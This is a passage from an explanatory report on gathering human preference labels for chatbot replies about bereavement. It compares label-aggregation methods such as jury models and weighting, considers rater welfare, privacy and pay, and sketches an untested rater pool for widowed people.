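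The 14% shows that the choice of jurors affected the decisions, but it doesn't measure whether the new decisions were better. Gordon and colleagues also tested toxicity scores rather than choices between chatbot replies, though a similar model could predict which of two replies each rater would choose.

For the example with replies A and B, the methods compare like this:

| Method | Support for A | Effect on the smaller group's preference |
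|---|---|---|
| Average all labels | 43% | It loses, and the final score hides the disagreement |
| Count experienced raters' labels nine times | 55% | It wins, but depends on few people |
| Separate reward models | 70% and 40% | It stays visible until the developer chooses |
| Jury with half its seats for experienced raters | 55% | It wins, and the developer can inspect each predicted vote |

A jury with half its seats for experienced raters gives the same average as weighting their ratings to count for half. The advantage of a jury is that the developer can change the seats for each topic without collecting new labels, giving widowed raters more seats for bereavement and dialysis patients more for kidney disease. A group with four of 12 seats will still lose a majority vote if the other eight jurors vote against it. Drawing many juries also doesn't help if the model's predictions for widowed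 raters are all wrong in the same way, which is a real danger when few of them supplied labels.

Research funders have also tried combining views through discussion. The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, a US funder, has patients score grant applications alongside scientists. Fleurence, Forsythe and colleagues (2014) studied its first round in *Engaging Patients and Stakeholders in Research Proposal Review*. Scientists alone scored 480 applications. Then 59 scientists, 21 patients and 31 other stakeholders, such as clinicians, scored applications before and after meeting in person. The groups' scores agreed little before the meeting and more closely afterwards. Of the 25 applications with the best final scores, only 13 had ranked in the top 25 when scientists scored alone.

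That change can't be attributed to the patients alone, because the second stage also involved different scientists and a discussion. Closer agreement also doesn't show whether the patients gave the scientists useful information or deferred to them. A developer who tries this with widowed raters and counselors should keep the scores from before the discussion.

### What the work costs raters

Rating replies about one's own loss can be painful. One participant in Arzberger and colleagues' study said that thinking back to childhood "can be a little bit emotional", and another felt guilty about having been better off than others. Some workers gave very short or unrelated answers, which the researchers interpreted as holding back. A quality check that rejects short answers would penalize workers who keep their answers brief to protect themselves.

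The clinicians who checked VERA-MH had access to mental health support from their employer, which freelance raters often lack. Bentley and colleagues' check also fell outside the US definition of research on human subjects, as did the ratings for Microsoft, because the clinicians were doing a job. A company might treat bereaved raters' work the same way, but it should still have someone independent review the risks, since these raters contribute their own history as well as their professional opinion.

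Privacy is harder to protect in a small pool. A 34-year-old widower's age, town and year of bereavement may identify him even without his name. One participant in Arzberger and colleagues' study was uncomfortable sharing personal details until she learned that the recruitment platform would not pass on her data. Developers can store the exact date of a death separately and give researchers only a range, such as "one to two years ago".

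Pay for raters varies widely. The CounselBench professionals received $20 to $35 for about 40 minutes, or roughly $30 to $52 an hour, while Arzberger and colleagues' crowdworkers received £9. If a developer recruits widowed people because they know something other raters don't, paying them the ordinary crowdwork rate is hard to justify. But higher pay attracts more false claims of experience, which is another reason not to advertise which experience qualifies.

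Raters can also face the burden of speaking for a group, which Davis calls compulsory representation. They may take it on without being asked. One of Arzberger and colleagues' participants wrote that her own psychological difficulties helped her understand "how people with mental disabilities must see the world". Guidelines can reduce this pressure by asking raters only what they themselves would have wanted.

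### An illustrative pool for replies about bereavement

The following design is an illustration, and nobody has tested it. It covers replies to people whose partner has died.

| Group | People | Main task |
|---|---|---|
| Widowed six months to two years ago | 100 | Choose the reply they would rather have received |
| Widowed more than two years ago | 100 | The same |
| Similar in age and background, never widowed | 200 | Choose the reply they would rather receive in that situation |
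| Bereavement counselors | 20 | Check accuracy and possible harm |

The developer prepares 100 messages, each with two replies. Every rater in the first three groups judges 20 pairs, in two sessions a few days apart, and writes a sentence explaining each choice. Each pair gets 40 choices from widowed raters and 40 from the others. With a pool of this size, the developer could reliably detect a difference in average score of about 0.28 standard deviations between widowed and other raters. A difference between the two widowed groups would have to be larger, about 0.40 standard deviations, to be detected as reliably.

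Each counselor checks 30 replies, so three counselors see every reply. If two of them consider a reply harmful, the developer removes it. If only one does, the counselors discuss it with two widowed raters before deciding. The counselors also say whether they have lost a partner.

Leaving out people in their first six months of bereavement protects them, but the pool then lacks the raters whose situation may be most like the users'. The developer could partly fill this gap by asking recently bereaved users whether the reply they received helped, if they agreed in advance to be asked.

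All raters can skip any message and stop at any time with full pay for the session. Before the first session, a randomly chosen half of each group spend a few minutes writing about a loss or another hard time in their own lives. If the two sessions take an hour in total, paying the 400 raters $30 an hour costs $12,000. Thirty hours of counselors' time at $50 an hour adds $1,500. Recruitment and support cost extra.

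The 8,000 choices would be too few to train a large reward model on their own. They could show whether the groups prefer different replies, and the developer could use them to check an AI judge or a jury model that labels many more pairs. For the jury, the developer might give six of the 12 seats to the recently widowed, four to those widowed earlier and two to the others, and publish that allocation. If widowed raters split almost evenly over a pair of replies, training the chatbot to prefer either one would make little sense. The chatbot could instead learn to ask the user whether they want practical help or to talk.

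After a few months, the developer could compare each group's choices with what bereaved users said had helped them. If the widowed raters' choices matched those reports no better than the other raters' did, accuracy would no longer be a reason to give their labels extra weight, though they might still be entitled to a say.
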